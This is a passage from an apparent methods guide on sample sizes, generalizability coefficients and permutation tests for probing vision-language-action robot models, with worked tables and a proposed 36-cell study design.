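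One likely cause is that the vector has a separate row of 2,048 numbers for each image token, so it can make different changes to different parts of the picture. Training could have fitted those changes to the two positions, left and right, where the objects always appeared. Mirroring the layouts prevents the vector from relying on only one side, but it can still rely on both positions.

Even the 20 successes don't show that the vector represents a bottle. The prompt always asked for the orange, and the bottle was the only other object, so a vector that meant "take the other one" would have produced the same result. Adding the vector while the prompt asks for the bottle would separate the two explanations. The arm should still choose the bottle if the vector represents the bottle, but switch to the orange if it represents the other object.

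## How many layouts, wordings and episodes does a study need?

Extra episodes and frames make a score more precise for the layouts and sentences already tested, but they give almost no information about others. For example, ETHRC's steering vector redirected the arm in its two training scenes but not in two new ones, and another 200 runs of the training scenes would not have revealed that failure.

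### Stimuli are a sample

A researcher who writes that a VLA "encodes the target object" usually means objects and instructions in general, but may have tested only three objects with one sentence each. The psychologist Herbert H. Clark objected to this kind of generalization in studies of language in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). As a general remedy, Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed a statistical model that treats both participants and stimuli as random samples, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012).

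A brain region that responds more to "chair" and "tree" than to "run" and "speak" may not respond more to nouns than to verbs in general, because these words differ in many ways besides grammar. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed several brain-imaging datasets and found that ignoring the variation between stimuli had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200% in most of them. In their simulations, adding stimuli reduced the inflation, but adding participants increased it. More participants give a more precise estimate for those particular words, which a researcher can mistake for a precise estimate for nouns and verbs in general. Extra frames from the same episodes can mislead a probing study in the same way.

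The arithmetic is simple. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, had two robots open doors and drawers on randomly assembled shelves. If a robot's score is an average over K layouts, with J attempts at each task, its variance is

(σ²_layout + B/J)/K,

where σ²_layout is the variance in difficulty between layouts and B is the variance due to luck in single attempts. Repeating attempts shrinks only the second term. Overall, the robot Spot opened 88% of drawers and the robot Stretch 64%, but one small subset of layouts gave Spot 65.0% and another gave Stretch 70.7%.

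The same formula works for a probe if K is the number of wordings and J is the number of test activations per wording. Suppose the probe's average accuracy is 70%, and its true accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Wordings | Activations per wording | Standard error of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
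| 8 | 125 | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 25 | 2.1 points |

Spreading the original 1,000 activations over eight wordings cuts the error by more than half, while collecting ten times as many activations improves the result by a tenth of a point.

Resampling tasks as well as episodes can change a study's conclusion, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. In one experiment, they gave OpenVLA several paraphrases of each instruction and executed the action in which the model was most confident. This raised success by 10.0 points over a single paraphrase. The 95% interval was 3.2 to 16.8 points when they resampled only episodes, but −1.6 to 22.0 when they also resampled the ten tasks. The experiment therefore shows a clear gain on these ten tasks, but it doesn't establish that the gain would extend to others.

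### How much of a score belongs to the model?

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and ratings, handles several kinds of sample at once. It applies the factorial model to a score instead of an activation. The score of a model with a given wording on a given set of items is an overall mean, plus a part for the model, one for the wording, one for the items, their interactions, and noise. Each part has a variance. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in an average score that reflects stable differences between models:

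Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)).

Here k is the number of wordings and n the number of item sets. σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw the variance from the model-by-wording interaction, σ²_mi the variance from the model-by-item interaction, and σ²_res the remaining variance. The formula leaves out wording effects that are the same for every model because they don't change the models' ranking. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a conventional target.

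Noël estimated these variances for the evaluation-awareness scores of four Qwen 2.5 models. Whether those scores rose or fell with model size had depended on the wording. The 400 benchmark prompts formed four item sets. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

| Wordings | Item sets | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.541 |

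From these figures, the model-by-wording variance works out to about 47 times the variance between models, and the model-by-item variance to about 3.5 times. Adding items can't reduce the model-by-wording variance, so the coefficient barely changes in the second row. In the third row, the wording term disappears, but a quarter of the item term remains, which keeps the coefficient near one half.

A low coefficient can also mean that the models hardly differ. If all four were equally aware of being tested, no set of wordings could rank them reliably. Noël also calculated how many wordings a study would need if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, and got about nine. The estimates are rough because they rest on four models. Similar coefficients for the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families reached 0.263, and OLMo-2's variances imply about ten wordings.

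Crossing wordings also yields fewer independent samples than combinations. Treating Noël's 36 pairs of descriptions as independent samples more than doubles the coefficient for the full design. The 36 cells of a robot study are no more independent than those pairs, because they combine six layouts with six instructions.

A high coefficient would not rule out a confound. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated language models that favour longer answers when grading students' written requests. Averaged over four prompts and three models, the grades had a coefficient of 0.93 and agreed well with simulated human graders, but neither result revealed the bias. A probe that reads location instead of object could be just as consistent across wordings.

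### Do these numbers carry over to robots?

No published study appears to have estimated these variances for probes on a VLA. Noël's numbers are a poor substitute because the wordings in that study defined the concept itself and were each a paragraph long. In a robot study, "pick up the can" and "grab the can" describe the same task, so the wording probably affects the probe less.

Some evidence comes from behavior. In Li and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Goal, replacing the training instruction with a paraphrase lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 36.8 points, OpenVLA-OFT's by 10.4 and π0.5's by 7.2. This is a large interaction between model and wording, but the activations may encode the target equally well under both wordings, with the loss arising later in the network. By contrast, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that in language models, the choice between three types of prompt, including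 its interactions with the model, accounted for little of the variance.

A pilot study is the only good way to find out how many layouts, wordings and episodes a study needs. The researcher should also run the variance estimates on simulated scores with no wording effect, because small samples can make one appear when there is none. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) ran this check for preference measurements.

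### One study from start to finish

The 36-cell design pairs each of six layouts of a can, a bottle and an orange with six instructions, three that name an object and three that name a place. The following sizes are a worked proposal for using this design to study one VLA in a simulator.

Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked wordings, and eight is convenient because it divides into halves. Each wording is a template, such as "pick up the …" or "grab the …", that takes either "can" or "object on the left". The researcher should write about twelve templates and have two people check them. A member of Li and colleagues' team checked 240 paraphrases that a language model had approved and found that 78 changed the task. At that rate, about eight of the twelve templates would be usable.

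Each layout also needs several seeds, meaning versions with slightly different object positions and lighting. Repeating exactly the same configuration may add little. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that a fine-tuned π0 behaved consistently when nothing in the scene changed, and so tested each configuration only once.

| Quantity | Calculation | Total |
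|---|---|---|
| Starting images | 6 layouts × 8 seeds | 48 |
| Sentences | 6 instructions × 8 templates | 48 |
| Forward passes | 48 images × 48 sentences | 2,304 |
| Rollouts | 36 cells × 8 | 288 |

A forward pass runs the network once on an image and a sentence, and here it supplies one activation vector from the moment before the arm moves. A rollout is a complete episode and takes far more compute. OpenVLA needs at least one forward pass for every action, so 2,304 passes take no more compute than about 23 episodes of 100 steps. Running an untrained copy as a baseline doubles this, which is still a small amount.

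The rollouts show whether the arm goes to the right object, which the researcher needs to know before interpreting a failed probe. Eight rollouts per cell are enough to use every template and every seed once. An 8-by-8 Latin square can assign them, with templates as rows, seeds as columns and six of its eight symbols as the instructions. This gives 144 rollouts for each type of instruction. If rollouts are independent, the standard error of the success rate for each type is at most 4.2 percentage points, but estimates for single cells are much less precise.

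Xie and Alanwar's simulated episodes took about six seconds each, so 288 would take about half an hour. Li and colleagues' took nearly a minute of processing time each, so 288 would take about four and a half hours. On real hardware, one person in Gläßer and colleagues' study ran about 150 trials in three days, so 288 would take nearly six days.

### Folds and a permutation test

The object probe trains on instructions that name an object and is tested on instructions that name a place. It should also be tested on layouts and templates that were not in its training set. The six layouts form two Latin squares and the eight templates are split into two halves, which gives four folds. In each fold, the probe trains on one square and one half (288 activations) and is tested on the other square and the other half (also 288). Across the four folds, each of the 1,152 place-instruction activations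 is used for testing exactly once. The location probe uses the same folds, but trains on instructions that name a place and is tested on instructions that name an object.

Those 1,152 activations provide much less information than 1,152 independent observations would. If accuracy varies between templates by the 10 points assumed above, the standard error is 3.8 points, while a formula that counts activations gives 1.4. With only eight templates, the 95% interval extends about 9 points either way, so the study could distinguish an accuracy of 70% from chance (33%) but not from 75%.

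The significance test uses the layout as its unit. In the place cells, the correct answer depends on the arrangement, so "on the left" means the can in the layout can–bottle–orange and the bottle in bottle–orange–can. The test keeps the probe's answers fixed, reassigns the arrangements among the layouts in each Latin square, and relabels all activations from a layout together. Each square has six possible assignments, including the true one, so the two squares together have 36. The p-value is the share of these 36 assignments in which the accuracy is at least as high as with the true labels.

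This test keeps the folds intact because every layout stays in its own square, and every shuffle preserves the balance between objects and places. The probes don't need retraining, since their training labels come from the names in the sentences. If the researcher reports the best of several layers, the result for each shuffle must also come from that shuffle's best layer.

With 36 possible assignments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or 0.028, however many seeds and frames there are. Shuffling individual activations could produce a far smaller p-value, but it would treat 192 test activations from one layout as independent. Adding a second set of three objects raises the number of assignments to 36 × 36 = 1,296 and lowers the minimum to 0.0008.

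A general claim also requires more objects. The six layouts cover every way to arrange three objects in three places, but three objects are a tiny sample of the things a robot might pick up. With four sets of three objects, the researcher could train the location probe on three sets and test it on the fourth. An object probe can't identify objects that weren't in its training data, so the researcher would have to train a separate one for each set. The four sets' scores would then show how much the result varies. Using four sets raises the total to 9,216 forward passes and 1,152 rollouts.

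Comparing two VLAs takes more wordings. Gläßer and colleagues give the number of layouts each robot needs to detect a true difference δ, and the formula applies equally to wordings:

K ≥ 2(z₁ + z₂)²(σ² + B/J)/δ².

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.8. With the figures above, detecting a 10-point difference requires 18 wordings per model. Testing both models on the same wordings would sharply reduce that number if each wording were equally hard for both, as Gläßer and colleagues assume for layouts. Noël's results suggest that wordings don't meet this condition, because the model-by-wording interaction was much larger than the differences between models. Using the same wordings is still sensible, but a researcher shouldn't count on needing fewer of them.

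### What to fix in advance and what to report

Before recording anything, the researcher should write down the layouts, sentences, seeds, folds, layer, tokens to average, type of probe and main score. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) is a good example. It generated its whole assignment of starting states and disturbances before testing any VLA, then used the same assignment for all of them.

Small technical choices belong on this list too. Noël wrote 12 versions of one analysis, all consistent with its published description, that differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other component. The instruction can also change unnoticed. *CoBoVLA* (2026) found that some modified copies of LIBERO read the instruction from a field where five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks are worded differently,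 so it is worth logging the exact string that reaches the model.

A reader needs the following to check the result:

- The number of planned, recorded and successful episodes in every cell, as well as the number of activations the probe used. ETHRC's table of successful episodes is what made it possible to check their imbalance.
- Every sentence, word for word.
- The score that each variable gets from every other variable alone, with the same folds and the same probe. In the proposed study, the instruction's words, the layout, the target location and the template should each predict the target object with 33% accuracy.
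- The accuracy for each fold, layout and wording. ETHRC published only averages over six layouts, and an average of 0.964 could mean 96% everywhere or 78% in one layout and 100% in the other five.
- The score of the untrained copy, the p-value, and the unit behind each standard error.

### When a smaller design is enough

If the budget is tight, the seeds should go first. The table uses the same assumptions as before.

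| Templates | Seeds per layout | Starting images | Forward passes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 48 | 2,304 | 3.8 points |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 576 | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 8 | 48 | 1,152 | 5.4 points |
| 2 | 8 | 48 | 576 | 7.6 points |

The second row suits a real robot because someone has to arrange the robot's table only 12 times, and the sentences add no setup work. The rollouts can wait until the probe has given a result worth explaining, which saves three quarters of the images and forward passes. Dropping half the layouts is a worse cut. It saves only half of the images and passes, and the three remaining layouts allow only six assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6.

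Three layouts can still be enough for a first look, when a failure would end the project and a success would lead to the full design. Fewer wordings are reasonable if the claim is narrower. For example, a warehouse robot that will only ever receive ten fixed commands can be tested on those ten. *Evo-DexBench* (2026) takes this approach with robot tasks. It calculates standard errors for a fixed set of tasks and states that they apply to that set. In Kishore's simulation, treating the three models as the only ones of interest raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98 without any new data, because the claim no longer extends to other models.
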